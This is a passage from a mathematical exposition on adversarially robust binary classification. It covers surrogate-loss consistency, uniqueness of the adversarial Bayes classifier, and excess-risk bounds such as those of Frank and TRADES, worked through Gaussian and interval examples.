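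In Example F with ρ = 0.5, G is 0 and G_φ is 0.5. The gaps do not cancel, so the bound allows an exact surrogate minimiser to have an excess adversarial error of 0.5. The minimiser w = (0.2, 0.98) has exactly this excess error, so the bound is tight. But it cannot guarantee a good classifier here, because the 0.5 stays on its right-hand side even when the surrogate risk is minimised exactly.

For multiclass problems, the thesis studies comp-sum losses, a family that includes cross-entropy. It introduces smooth adversarial versions of these losses, which add a smooth term to account for the attack, and proves H-consistency bounds for them. The smooth versions suit gradient methods better than the ρ-margin loss.

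## Two overlapping Gaussians: when convex losses still work

Example E shows that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for all distributions, but a learner faces only one distribution. Example G has two smooth, overlapping classes. For this distribution, every convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is also adversarially consistent below a certain attack radius, but not at or above it. As in Examples A to E, f may be any measurable function.

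The inputs are real numbers, and the two labels are equally likely. Inputs with label -1 are normally distributed with mean 0, and those with label +1 are normally distributed with mean 1. Both distributions have standard deviation 1. Their densities cross at 0.5, so without an attack the Bayes classifier predicts +1 above 0.5 and -1 below. It errs with probability Φ(-0.5), about 0.309, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

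### An attack that shifts the means

Suppose ε is at most 0.5 and the attacker moves every +1 input left by ε and every -1 input right by ε. The classes remain normal with standard deviation 1, but their means become 1-ε and ε, which are 1-2ε apart. The threshold at 0.5 is still the best ordinary classifier on the attacked data, with error Φ(ε-0.5). By the minimax inequality, no classifier can have a lower adversarial error.

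To check that this attack is optimal, we compute the adversarial error of the threshold classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier can make it misclassify any +1 input up to 0.5+ε and any -1 input above 0.5-ε. Such inputs have probability Φ(ε-0.5) within each class, so the adversarial error is also Φ(ε-0.5). This equals the lower bound, so both the attack and the classifier are optimal.

At ε = 0.5 the attacked classes coincide and the lowest error is 1/2. It stays at 1/2 for larger radii, because the attacker can still shift each class by 0.5 and a constant classifier never has an error above 1/2.

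The label probability after the attack is

η\*(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-(1-2ε)(x-0.5))).

It increases with x when ε < 0.5, so the best prediction at each attacked point, as a function of x, never decreases. The worst point in any ball is then its left end for label +1 and its right end for label -1, which is where the fixed attack sends the input. From this, Frank proves that the shift is optimal for every surrogate loss too. (Frank and Niles-Weed showed that every distribution has at least one attack that is optimal for all losses at once, although, as Example B illustrates, other attacks may be optimal only for some of them.)

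For the logistic loss, the best function is the straight line f(x) = (1-2ε)(x-0.5). Its slope falls from 1 without an attack to 0 at ε = 0.5.

| ε | Means after the attack | η\* at x = 1 | Lowest error | Lowest hinge risk | Lowest logistic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.622 | 0.309 | 0.617 | 0.582 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.550 | 0.421 | 0.841 | 0.674 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.460 | 0.920 | 0.688 |
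| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.693 |

### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

Whether a convex loss works depends on how many different classifiers are optimal. In ordinary classification, two classifiers count as the same if they agree almost everywhere. Example D shows that this convention fails under attack, because changing a classifier's output at a single point can raise its adversarial error.

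Frank (2024) proposes a replacement in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (published in the SIAM Journal on Mathematics of Data Science in 2026). Let A₁ and A₂ be the sets where two adversarial Bayes classifiers output +1. The two classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ is also the +1 set of an adversarial Bayes classifier. In other words, any labelling of the points where the two disagree is still optimal. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy.

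In one of Frank's distributions, classifiers with the same optimal adversarial error disagree on some inputs and differ in ordinary error. Inputs between -0.25 and 0.25 have label -1 and density 0.2, and the rest of the interval from -1 to 1 has label +1 and density 0.6. At ε = 0.15, answering +1 everywhere is optimal and gives an adversarial error of 0.1, the total mass of label -1. Changing the answer to -1 on any part of the interval from -0.1 to 0.1 leaves this error unchanged, because an attacker cannot move any +1 input into that interval but can move every -1 input out of it. The ordinary error falls from 0.10 to 0.06 if the classifier answers -1 on all of that interval.

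In Example G at ε = 0.5, "always +1" and "always -1" are both optimal, and they disagree everywhere. They would be equivalent only if every Borel set were optimal, but the classifier that outputs +1 only at the point 1 is not. An attacker can turn every +1 input into an error, which contributes 0.5 to the adversarial error, and can move any -1 input between 0.5 and 1.5 onto the point 1, which adds 0.121. The total of 0.621 exceeds the constant classifiers' error of 0.5, so the two constant classifiers are not equivalent.

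When the data have a density, uniqueness up to degeneracy has a quicker test. Frank proves that it holds exactly when all adversarial Bayes classifiers have the same amount of error on label -1, or equivalently on label +1. Here "always +1" errs only on label -1, and "always -1" errs only on label +1.

### Why the threshold is the only optimum below ε = 0.5

Frank also gives a procedure for finding every adversarial Bayes classifier on a line. If the data have a density, each one is equivalent to a set whose intervals and the gaps between them are all longer than 2ε. An attack can then reach at most one boundary point from any input, so one can differentiate the error with respect to each boundary point separately.

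Let p₁ and p₀ be the densities of the two classes, including their weights. At a point a where the answer changes from -1 to +1 as x increases, the attacker causes errors on +1 inputs up to a+ε and on -1 inputs from a-ε. Moving a to the right adds errors of the first kind and removes errors of the second. At an optimum the two effects must balance:

p₁(a+ε) = p₀(a-ε).

At a point b where the answer changes from +1 to -1, the condition is p₀(b+ε) = p₁(b-ε). In Example G with ε < 0.5, b = 0.5 is the only solution of either equation.

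The second derivative shows which solutions are minima. At b = 0.5 it is negative, so a classifier that answers +1 below 0.5 and -1 above can lower its error by moving the boundary in either direction. At a = 0.5 it is a positive number times 1-2ε, so it is positive when ε is below 0.5. This leaves the threshold classifier, with error Φ(ε-0.5), and the two constant classifiers, with error 1/2. The threshold classifier has the lower error for every ε below 0.5.

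The threshold is then unique in a stricter sense than the definition requires. Both labels occur everywhere on the line, so by another of Frank's theorems, changing the classifier's answer anywhere except at 0.5 makes it suboptimal.

At ε = 0.5, every threshold has an adversarial error of 1/2. For larger ε, the threshold at 0.5 is the worst. At ε = 0.6, for example, its adversarial error is 0.540, while constant classifiers still have an error of 0.5.

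### The theorem for a single distribution

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, published in the European Journal of Applied Mathematics in 2025, connects this property to surrogate losses. Here the requirement on minimising sequences applies to one distribution at a time. The main theorem is:

*Suppose the data have a density, and let φ be a consistent loss with C\*_φ(1/2) = φ(0). Then φ is adversarially consistent for that distribution if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.*

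Every convex loss satisfies the equation, so the theorem covers the hinge, squared hinge, exponential and logistic losses. In Example G, each of them is adversarially consistent if and only if ε < 0.5.

The printed theorem omits the word "consistent", but its proofs assume consistency. Bartlett and colleagues' convex loss with a kink at zero shows why this assumption is needed. Predicting zero minimises its expected value whenever the label probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3. In Example G at ε = 0.3, η\* lies in this range at every point within 1.73 of 0.5. A minimising sequence can therefore take small values of either sign there, even though the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique.

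For data with a density, uniqueness has an equivalent form that is easier to use:

*Some optimal attack puts no mass on points where η\* = 1/2.*

In Example G at ε = 0.3, η\* equals 1/2 only at the point 0.5, which has probability zero. At ε = 0.5, all the attacked mass has η\* = 1/2.

### Predictions that hover near zero

Suppose first that the attacked data have no mass at η\* = 1/2. The consistency proof for the ρ-margin loss needed predictions near zero to have an expected loss a fixed amount above the optimum. For a convex loss, this fails only as η\* approaches 1/2. One can therefore choose a small r > 0 and set aside the points where η\* is within r of 1/2. On the rest of the data, predictions near zero or of the wrong sign have an expected loss at least a fixed amount above the optimum, so a minimising sequence can make them only on a vanishing share of the data. Since there is no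 mass at exactly 1/2, the mass set aside tends to zero as r does, and the earlier argument still applies.

This direction holds even without a density, as long as the attack is optimal for φ. It applies to Example B, where the even split gives η\* = 0.6 at both attacked points, so any consistent convex loss is adversarially consistent there. This is true even though another attack, the pairing, is optimal for the 0-1 error and puts mass on points with η\* = 1/2. The direction also applies to every distribution whose lowest adversarial error is zero, such as Example D, because for these distributions no attack can make the two labels equally likely on a set of positive mass.

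Now suppose that the optimal classifier is not unique. The proof uses a version of η\* that is defined at every point of the space, including those without attacked mass. The sets where this function is above 1/2 and where it is at least 1/2 are both adversarial Bayes classifiers. Without uniqueness, some set à between them is not optimal. The proof then constructs a sequence of functions as follows:

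1. Where η\* is not 1/2, fₙ takes the best prediction for φ, cut off at a large finite value if that prediction is infinite.
2. Where η\* = 1/2, fₙ is 1/n on à and -1/n elsewhere.

As n grows, the surrogate risk tends to its lowest value, because zero is an optimal prediction at η\* = 1/2. The sign of fₙ does not change with n, so its adversarial error remains that of Ã. This step needs the density assumption, because without it, mass at η\* = 1/2 does not guarantee that a suitable Ã exists.

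In Example G at ε = 0.5, η\* is 1/2 everywhere and one can choose Ã to be the single point 1, which gives an adversarial error of 0.621 for every n. Continuous functions fail too, as in Example E. The logistic risk of the lines f(x) = δ(x-0.5) approaches its lowest value as δ tends to zero, yet at ε = 0.6 they all have an adversarial error of 0.540. A small-amplitude wave such as δ sin(2πx/ε) takes both signs in every ball, so an attack can make it misclassify every input, even though its hinge risk is only 1+δ.

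### Why the distribution did not matter before

In ordinary classification, a convex loss with φ′(0) < 0 is consistent for every distribution. This includes distributions where η = 1/2 everywhere, because the sign of a prediction does not affect the error there when there is no attack.

Setting ε = 0 in the definition of uniqueness gives the same contrast. If two classifiers are both optimal without an attack, then either answer is optimal at almost every input where they disagree. Any mixture of the two is therefore optimal, so every distribution satisfies the definition. The condition on η\* can still fail, because a distribution can have mass at η = 1/2. This is why Frank states the equivalence of the two conditions only for ε > 0.

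### How common the failures are

Frank describes the situations in which convex losses fail as "rather atypical". Example G is an ordinary distribution, yet convex losses fail on it for every ε ≥ 0.5. This failure requires the two classes to be exactly balanced. Suppose label +1 has probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. For ε ≥ 0.5, the attacker can still make the two classes coincide in shape, but η\* is then 0.6 everywhere, and "always +1" is the only optimum. For smaller ε, η\* equals 1/2 at just one point. With these class probabilities, convex losses that are consistent in the ordinary sense are therefore adversarially consistent at every radius.

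The failure in Example G also occurs at a radius where no classifier can do better than a coin toss. The same is true in higher dimensions for two equally likely Gaussians with identity covariance and a Euclidean attack. Shifting each class along the line between the means is again optimal, and uniqueness fails once ε reaches half the distance between the means.

Frank's other examples vary widely:

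- **Equal means.** If both classes are normal with mean 0 but different standard deviations, the optimum can be unique at every radius. With equal weights and standard deviations of 1 for label +1 and 2 for label -1, the best classifier answers +1 between -1.36 and 1.36 without an attack, and between about -3.57 and 3.57 at ε = 1. It remains unique even though its adversarial error is then 0.494, barely better than a constant.
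- **Sloping densities.** On the interval from -1 to 1, let p₀ = (1+x)/6 and p₁ = (1-x)/3. Uniqueness fails only at ε = √(3/2) - 1, about 0.225. Below this radius a threshold is optimal, above it "always +1" is, and at the radius itself they tie.
- **A step in η.** Let the inputs be uniform on the same interval, with η = 1/4 up to zero and 3/4 above it. Uniqueness fails for every ε > 0, although the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique and η is never near 1/2.

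The last example is the most serious because convex losses fail there at small radii, where useful classifiers exist. At ε = 0.1, every threshold between -0.1 and 0.1 has the lowest adversarial error, 0.325, because moving the threshold within this range exchanges errors on one label for equally many on the other. A classifier that outputs +1 above 0.1 and at the single point -0.1 has an adversarial error of 0.4, and a convex loss can't exclude a sequence of functions with these signs. The distribution also satisfies Massart's noise condition, so the condition can hold for η without holding for η\*. However, the exact tie depends on η being constant on each side of zero, and Frank notes that one would hope for a unique optimal adversarial classifier at small ε when the distribution is regular enough and its Bayes classifier is unique. No one has proved this in general, and there is no general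 method for finding all the optimal classifiers in more than one dimension.

Even where convex losses fail, the harm is bounded. For the hinge loss, the lowest conditional risk is 2 min(η, 1-η), so by the minimax theorems the lowest adversarial hinge risk is exactly twice the lowest adversarial error. The hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so the adversarial error along a minimising sequence is, in the limit, at most twice its lowest value. A small change to the consistency proof, keeping the mass at η\* = 1/2, gives the same bound for every consistent loss. The excess adversarial error is then at most half of that mass in the limit, and every classifier has an adversarial error at least that large. Examples A and E reach the factor of two. When the lowest adversarial error is small, using a convex loss can therefore add only a small error in the limit.

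When there is a near tie, training can still reach a risk close to the optimum and produce a classifier that does badly under attack. In Example G at ε = 0.49, the logistic loss is adversarially consistent, but its lowest risk is only about 0.00005 below ln 2. A function that takes the values 0.0001 and -0.0001 in every ball is wrong on every input under attack, yet its logistic risk is only about 0.0001 above the optimum. At ε = 0.3, any function that takes both signs in every ball has a logistic risk at least 0.0196 above the optimum.

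## Two separated intervals: from consistency to rates

Consistency describes the limit of a minimising sequence, but training always stops before the limit. In Example G at ε = 0.49, the logistic loss was adversarially consistent, yet a function with a risk only about 0.0001 above the optimum could be wrong on every input under attack. A surrogate risk bound addresses this problem by limiting a function's excess adversarial error in terms of its excess adversarial surrogate risk. Frank published such bounds in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025 for the worst-case surrogate risks that adversarial training normally minimises.

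### Example H: an attack with nothing to gain

In Example H, from the same paper, the inputs are uniform on the two intervals [-1-δ, -δ] and [δ, 1+δ]. The label probability η is 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right. The attack radius ε is at most δ, so no attack can move an input past zero.

A classifier that answers -1 below zero and +1 above it gives the more likely label at every input, with or without an attack, so its adversarial error is 1/4, the same as the lowest ordinary error. Predicting -1 below zero and 1 above it also gives the lowest ordinary hinge risk, 0.5, and predicting -ln 3 below zero and ln 3 above it gives the lowest ordinary logistic risk, about 0.562. An attack raises neither risk. By the minimax theorem, leaving the data in place is then an optimal attack, so η\* = η.

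### Massart's noise condition

We now write Massart's noise condition, which appeared with linear classifiers, as

|η(x) - 1/2| ≥ α at almost every input x,

where α > 0 is half of the earlier ξ. Example H satisfies it with α = 1/4. Massart and Nédélec introduced the condition in 2006 to show that learners need fewer samples when no input is close to a coin toss. It also improves the classical surrogate bound, which for the logistic loss otherwise involves a square root. Frank shows that, without an attack,

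R(f) - R* ≤ (R_φ(f) - R*_φ) / D, where D = φ(0) - C*_φ(1/2 - α),

provided that D is positive. For a convex loss, a wrong prediction has an expected loss of at least φ(0), as in Step 3, so it adds at least D to the surrogate risk and at most 1 to the error.

In Example H, D is 0.5 for the hinge loss and about 0.131 for the logistic loss, so the constants 1/D are 2 and about 7.6. These constants are larger than necessary because a wrong prediction in this example adds only 1/2 to the error. For the hinge loss, the classical bound Ψ gives a constant of 1.

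The adversarial version, Frank's Theorem 11, has the same form:

R^ε(f) - inf R^ε ≤ ((3+√5)/2) · (R^ε_φ(f) - inf R^ε_φ) / D.

The factor is about 2.618, which raises the constants in Example H to about 5.2 for the hinge loss and 20 for the logistic loss. If the excess hinge risk is 0.01, the excess adversarial error is at most 0.052. For the same excess logistic risk, the bound is 0.20.

The noise condition now applies to η\*, the label probability under some attack that is optimal for φ. This makes no difference in Example H, but in general it does. In Example B, every label is certain, so the data satisfy Massart's condition with α = 1/2. But the even split gives η\* = 0.6 at both attacked points, so the theorem's assumption holds with α of only 0.1. The theorem's constants are then about 13 for the hinge loss and 130 for the logistic loss.

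For adversarially consistent losses, D is positive even at α = 0, so the bound holds for every distribution, without a noise condition. The constant is about 11.3 for the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1 and about 5.2 for the ρ-margin loss. Frank and Niles-Weed had already proved a bound with constant 1 for the ρ-margin loss, so Frank notes that the factor (3+√5)/2 may not be optimal.

### The proof in three regions

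Frank shows that an attack that is optimal for φ is also optimal for the 0-1 error, so one fixed attack can be used for both risks. As in the consistency proof for the ρ-margin loss, each excess risk then splits into the ordinary excess risk of f on the attacked data and the shortfall of the fixed attack, which is the extra loss an attacker could cause by responding to f.

The aim is to bound each term of the 0-1 split by the corresponding surrogate term. Consider an input x with label +1 that the attack moves to x′. The argument for label -1 is the same with the signs reversed. Let β be a positive number, chosen below, and divide the pairs (x, x′) into three regions.

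The attack already achieves the worst case when f is positive on the whole ball around x, or when f is zero or negative at x′. The 0-1 shortfall is then zero, so only the ordinary excess error at x′ remains. The classical inequality bounds this error by 1/D times the ordinary excess surrogate loss at x′.

If the attack falls short and f(x′) ≥ β, then f is positive at x′ but zero or negative elsewhere in the ball, so the 0-1 shortfall is 1. The worst surrogate loss in the ball is at least φ(0), while the loss at x′ is at most φ(β). The surrogate shortfall is therefore at least φ(0) - φ(β), which is enough to bound the 0-1 shortfall. The classical inequality again bounds the ordinary excess error.

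**The attack falls short, and 0 < f(x′) < β.** The surrogate shortfall can be almost zero here, as it was for the functions with values ±1/n in Example E, so the bound has to come from the ordinary excess surrogate loss. Both f(x′) and -f(x′) are below β, so the loss under either label is at least φ(β), and the ordinary excess surrogate loss is at least φ(β) - C*_φ(1/2 - α). This single term must bound both the 0-1 shortfall and the ordinary excess error.

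The choice of β divides D between the last two regions. Let t be the fraction for which φ(0) - φ(β) = tD, so that φ(β) - C*_φ(1/2 - α) = (1-t)D. In units of 1/D, the second region then requires a constant of 1/t and the third requires 1 + 1/(1-t). Increasing t lowers the constant for the second region and raises it for the third. The two constants are equal when t² - 3t + 1 = 0, which gives t = (3-√5)/2, about 0.382, and a constant of (3+√5)/2. In Example H, the resulting β is about 0.19 for the hinge loss and 0.10 for the logistic loss.

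These are the three cases of the earlier consistency proof, now with explicit constants. The noise condition on η\* excludes the label probabilities at which zero is nearly optimal for a convex loss.

### Adding up both labels at each destination

The factor 2.618 arises because the proof handles each label separately. One can remove it by combining the two labels at each destination x′.

Suppose f(x′) > 0, so the prediction is already wrong for label -1. Let u be the share of the +1 mass arriving at x′ for which the ball around the original input contains a point where f is zero or negative. For that share, the worst loss is at least φ(0). For the rest it is at least φ(f(x′)), and for label -1 it is at least φ(-f(x′)), which is no smaller than φ(0). The expected worst-case loss at x′ is therefore at least

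(1-u) C_φ(η\*, f(x′)) + u φ(0),

while the expected adversarial error is exactly

(1-u) C(η\*, f(x′)) + u.

The classical inequality applies to the parts multiplied by 1-u. In the parts multiplied by u, the excess error 1 - min(η\*, 1-η\*) is at most 1, and the excess surrogate loss is at least φ(0) - C\*_φ(η\*) ≥ D. The case f(x′) ≤ 0 is symmetric. Averaging over the attacked data gives the adversarial bound with the classical constant 1/D.

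For losses with C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), including all convex ones, keeping the exact excess error gives a slightly smaller constant:

(1/2 + α) / D.

No smaller constant works for every distribution with the same α. In Example H, a function that takes tiny values of both signs in every ball has an adversarial error of 1, so its excess error is 3/4. Its surrogate risk approaches φ(0) as those values shrink, so its excess surrogate risk tends to D. The table compares the constants for this example.

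| Loss | D at α = 1/4 | Classical constant 1/D | Frank's adversarial constant | Smallest adversarial constant in Example H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.500 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Squared hinge | 0.250 | 4.0 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| Exponential | 0.134 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 5.6 |
| Logistic | 0.131 | 7.6 | 20.0 | 5.7 |
| ρ-margin | 0.750 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The last column is smaller than the classical constant because the classical constant counts every wrong prediction as adding 1 to the error. However, the best constant is worse under attack. For the hinge loss, it rises from 1 to 1.5.

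### Why the noise condition must hold after the attack

The step distribution from the previous section is Example H with δ = 0, and it showed that Massart's condition on the original data is not enough. For δ > 0, the same failure begins once ε exceeds δ, because the attacker can then move inputs from either side past zero.

Let s = ε - δ be at most 1/3. An optimal attack makes η\* = 1/2 between -s and s, and every threshold in that range attains the lowest possible adversarial error, 1/4 + 3s/4. A classifier that answers +1 above s and also at the single point -s has an adversarial error of 1/4 + 3s/2. The functions in a minimising sequence for a convex loss can have these signs, so no bound can guarantee that the excess error goes to zero.

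The guarantee disappears abruptly as ε passes δ, but the possible excess error grows gradually. For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.11, the lowest adversarial error is 0.2575, and a minimising sequence of a convex loss can have a limiting error of 0.265. This agrees with the general rule that the excess is at most half of the attacked mass with η\* = 1/2.

Frank cites an example from earlier work to show that the condition on η does not imply the condition on η\*, and leaves open which assumptions on the original data guarantee the noise condition for η\*.

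Zhong also proves linear adversarial bounds under Massart's condition, for the worst-case hinge and sigmoid losses with linear models and neural networks. The condition can apply to the original η there because the bounds contain minimizability gaps, which account for the conflict between neighbouring inputs. In Example A the labels are certain, so the condition holds with α = 1/2, but the hinge gap is 1 and the 0-1 gap is 1/2. A bound with constant 1 then allows an excess adversarial error of 1/2 even when the excess hinge risk is zero. Frank's bound contains no gaps, so the effect of the conflict has to appear in η\*.

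### When the lowest adversarial error is zero

If some classifier can withstand every attack on almost every input, a much simpler bound holds:

R^ε(f) ≤ R^ε_φ(f) / φ(0).

This situation arises in Example H if every label on the left is -1 and every label on the right is +1, again with ε ≤ δ. More generally, it arises whenever the two classes are more than 2ε apart. If the classes have densities, a distance of exactly 2ε is also enough, because only a set of probability zero can then reach the boundary.

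To prove the bound, Frank notes that no attack can mix the labels when the lowest adversarial error is zero. Under every attack, η′ is 0 or 1 almost everywhere, so the lowest conditional surrogate risk is zero. The lowest adversarial surrogate risk is then also zero, by the minimax theorem. The last step is to compare the two losses at each input. An input counts as an error under attack only if f has the wrong sign or is zero somewhere in the ball around that input, and the worst surrogate loss there is then at least φ(0).

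The constant is 1 for the hinge loss and about 1.44 for the logistic loss. Theorem 11 also covers this case, with α = 1/2, but its constant is 2.618 times larger. Summing over both labels at each destination gives exactly the simpler bound, since (1/2 + α)/D equals 1/φ(0) at α = 1/2.

### When η\* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2

Many distributions with a unique adversarial Bayes classifier satisfy no noise condition. In Example G, η\* passes continuously through 1/2, so the only possible α is zero and D is zero for a convex loss. Frank's third bound covers such cases and depends on how much of the attacked data lies near η\* = 1/2.

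Let h(z) be the share of the attacked data with |η\* - 1/2| ≤ z, and let H be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below h. Let E be the excess adversarial surrogate risk of f, and let Λ = Ψ⁻¹(E/6), where Ψ is the function from the classical bound. For small E, the excess adversarial error is at most

6Λ + 6√(2e · H(Λ) · ln(1/(2H(Λ)))).

The first term resembles the classical bound, while the second depends on the distribution through H. If no attacked mass lies exactly at η\* = 1/2, H is continuous with H(0) = 0, so both terms tend to zero as E does.

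The proof uses the same three regions, but β now depends on η\*(x′). Setting φ(β) = ½(φ(0) + C*_φ(η\*)) divides the available surrogate loss equally between the second and third regions. The 0-1 shortfall is then at most 2/(φ(0) - C*_φ(η\*)) times the relevant surrogate term. This factor grows without bound as η\* approaches 1/2, so one cannot take it outside the average as a constant.

Frank separates the factor from the surrogate term with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which introduces the square root. The factor's average might still be infinite, so the proof first applies a concave function built from H and Ψ⁻¹ to the surrogate terms, raised to a power r below 1. Choosing the best r produces the logarithm. The number 6 is the product of three regions and two labels, and Frank describes it as an artefact of the proof.

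### Two Gaussians as the radius grows

For two equally likely Gaussians with means μ₀ < μ₁ and common standard deviation σ, the optimal attack moves the means towards each other until they are m = μ₁ - μ₀ - 2ε apart. If μ₁ - μ₀ ≤ √2σ, the function h is concave, so H = h. The line through zero with the same initial slope as H then lies above H.

To find this slope, note that η\* is within z of 1/2 when x is within

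(σ²/m) ln((1/2 + z)/(1/2 - z))

of the midpoint between the means. For small z this distance is about 4σ²z/m. The density of the attacked data at the midpoint is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), and the interval extends to both sides, so

H(z) ≤ min(1, 8σz/(m√(2π))),

where 8/√(2π) is about 3.19.

The preprint of Frank's paper gives 16σ²z/m instead. This cannot be right in general, because H and z are pure numbers while σ²/m has the dimension of a length. Changing the unit from metres to millimetres would change the bound by a factor of 1,000. The calculation appears to have lost the factor 1/σ in the Gaussian density. At σ = 1, the printed bound is valid but about five times too large. At σ = 0.1 and m = 0.1, the true initial slope is about 2.8 and the printed one is 1.6, so the inequality is false. Replacing σ² with σ corrects the bound without changing its dependence on 1/m.

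As ε approaches half the distance between the means, where uniqueness fails, m tends to zero and the upper bound on H rises to 1.

The numerical guarantee is weak well before then. In Example G at ε = 0.3, Frank's bound falls below 1 only when the excess hinge risk is below about 0.0006 or the excess logistic risk is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Adding up both labels at each destination gives a sharper result here too. Let a = |η\* - 1/2| at some attacked point. For a convex loss, an excess error of 1/2 + a at that point requires an excess surrogate loss of Ψ(2a), and a smaller excess error requires proportionally less. Since Ψ(2a) is smallest where η\* is closest to 1/2, errors at those points give the largest excess error for a given excess surrogate risk.

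In Example G, these points form an interval around 0.5. Let f alternate rapidly between tiny positive and negative values on that interval, and equal the best prediction for φ outside it. Under attack, f is wrong for both labels on the attacked data in the interval and optimal elsewhere. The width of the interval determines both excess risks, so one can compute the largest excess adversarial error exactly.

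| ε | Attacked data with η\* within 0.01 of 1/2 | Largest excess error, hinge excess 0.001 | Largest excess error, logistic excess 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 0.031 | 0.146 |
| 0.3 | 7.8% | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| 0.4 | 15.8% | 0.063 | 0.357 |
| 0.49 | 95% | 0.198 | 0.504 |

At ε = 0.49, the lowest adversarial error is about 0.496, so the logistic entry is as large as an excess error can be. Even at ε = 0.1, a logistic risk within 0.001 of its optimum allows an adversarial error much higher than the lowest possible.

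For a fixed ε between 0 and 0.5, the largest excess error shrinks in proportion to E^(1/2) for the hinge loss and E^(1/3) for the logistic loss. Frank's bound gives E^(1/2) and E^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Without an attack, the exponents in Example G are 1 and 2/3. The attack halves them because it can make a function wrong for both labels near η\* = 1/2, where an ordinary wrong prediction would add almost nothing to the excess error.

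Frank lists the optimality of the 2025 bounds as an open problem. These calculations show that both the factor in the linear bound and the logistic exponent for Gaussians can be improved. They do not determine the best bound for every distribution, because the geometry of other distributions may prevent a function from being wrong for both labels exactly where η\* is closest to 1/2. It is also unresolved how the bounds combine with finite-sample error and whether they can improve the bounds for restricted classes of functions.

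Changing the classifier's threshold can also help. Frank cites Li and Telgarsky (2023), who prove a surrogate bound for convex losses when the threshold can be chosen instead of fixed at zero. In Example E, the functions fₙ take only the values 1/n and -1/n, so a threshold of 1/n turns each into a constant classifier, whose adversarial error is the optimal 1/2.

### The TRADES bound

An earlier bound has a different reference point. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the same split of adversarial error that Bungert and colleagues later used, and call the mass that the attack adds to the ordinary error the boundary error. Applying the classical bound to the ordinary error alone gives

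R^ε(f) - R* ≤ Ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) - R*_φ) + boundary error.

The boundary error can be replaced by an upper bound that a network can be trained to minimise. This bound is the average over inputs x of the largest value of φ(f(x′)f(x)/λ) over points x′ in the ball around x, where λ > 0 is a tuning parameter and φ must satisfy φ(0) ≥ 1. It does not involve the label, and it is small if f has the same sign and a large enough absolute value throughout the ball.

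Their training method, TRADES, minimises the sum of the ordinary surrogate risk and this second term. It leaves out Ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and uses λ to balance the two terms. The method won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, ahead of about 2,000 submissions.

The left side of the inequality is the adversarial error minus R*, the lowest ordinary error. In Example H, the lowest ordinary and adversarial errors are both 1/4, so the left side is the excess adversarial error. With the hinge loss and λ ≤ 1, the function that equals -1 below zero and 1 above it makes both terms on the right zero, and the bound is exact. In Example G at ε = 0.3, however, the lowest ordinary error is 0.309 and the lowest adversarial error is 0.421, so the left side, and therefore the right side, is always at least 0.112.

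Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into cells of width ε, labelled alternately -1 and +1. The ordinary Bayes classifier makes no errors without an attack, but an attacker can make it misclassify every input. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of 1/2 with or without an attack, and this is the lowest possible adversarial error. Since R* is zero, the left side of the bound is at least 1/2 for every function. For the constant f = 1 with the hinge loss and λ ≤ 1, the second term on the right is zero but the first is 1, so the bound is trivial even for an optimal adversarial classifier.

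Zhang and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight. For every θ between 0 and 1, some distribution, function and λ make the left side equal to θ and bring the two sides arbitrarily close together. This does not conflict with the last example, because tightness requires only one favourable distribution for each θ. The bound limits how far a classifier can be from the best performance without an attack, and λ controls the weight of each part of the training objective. In the example with alternating cells, the solution tends to the ordinary Bayes classifier as λ grows and to the constant classifier as λ tends to zero.
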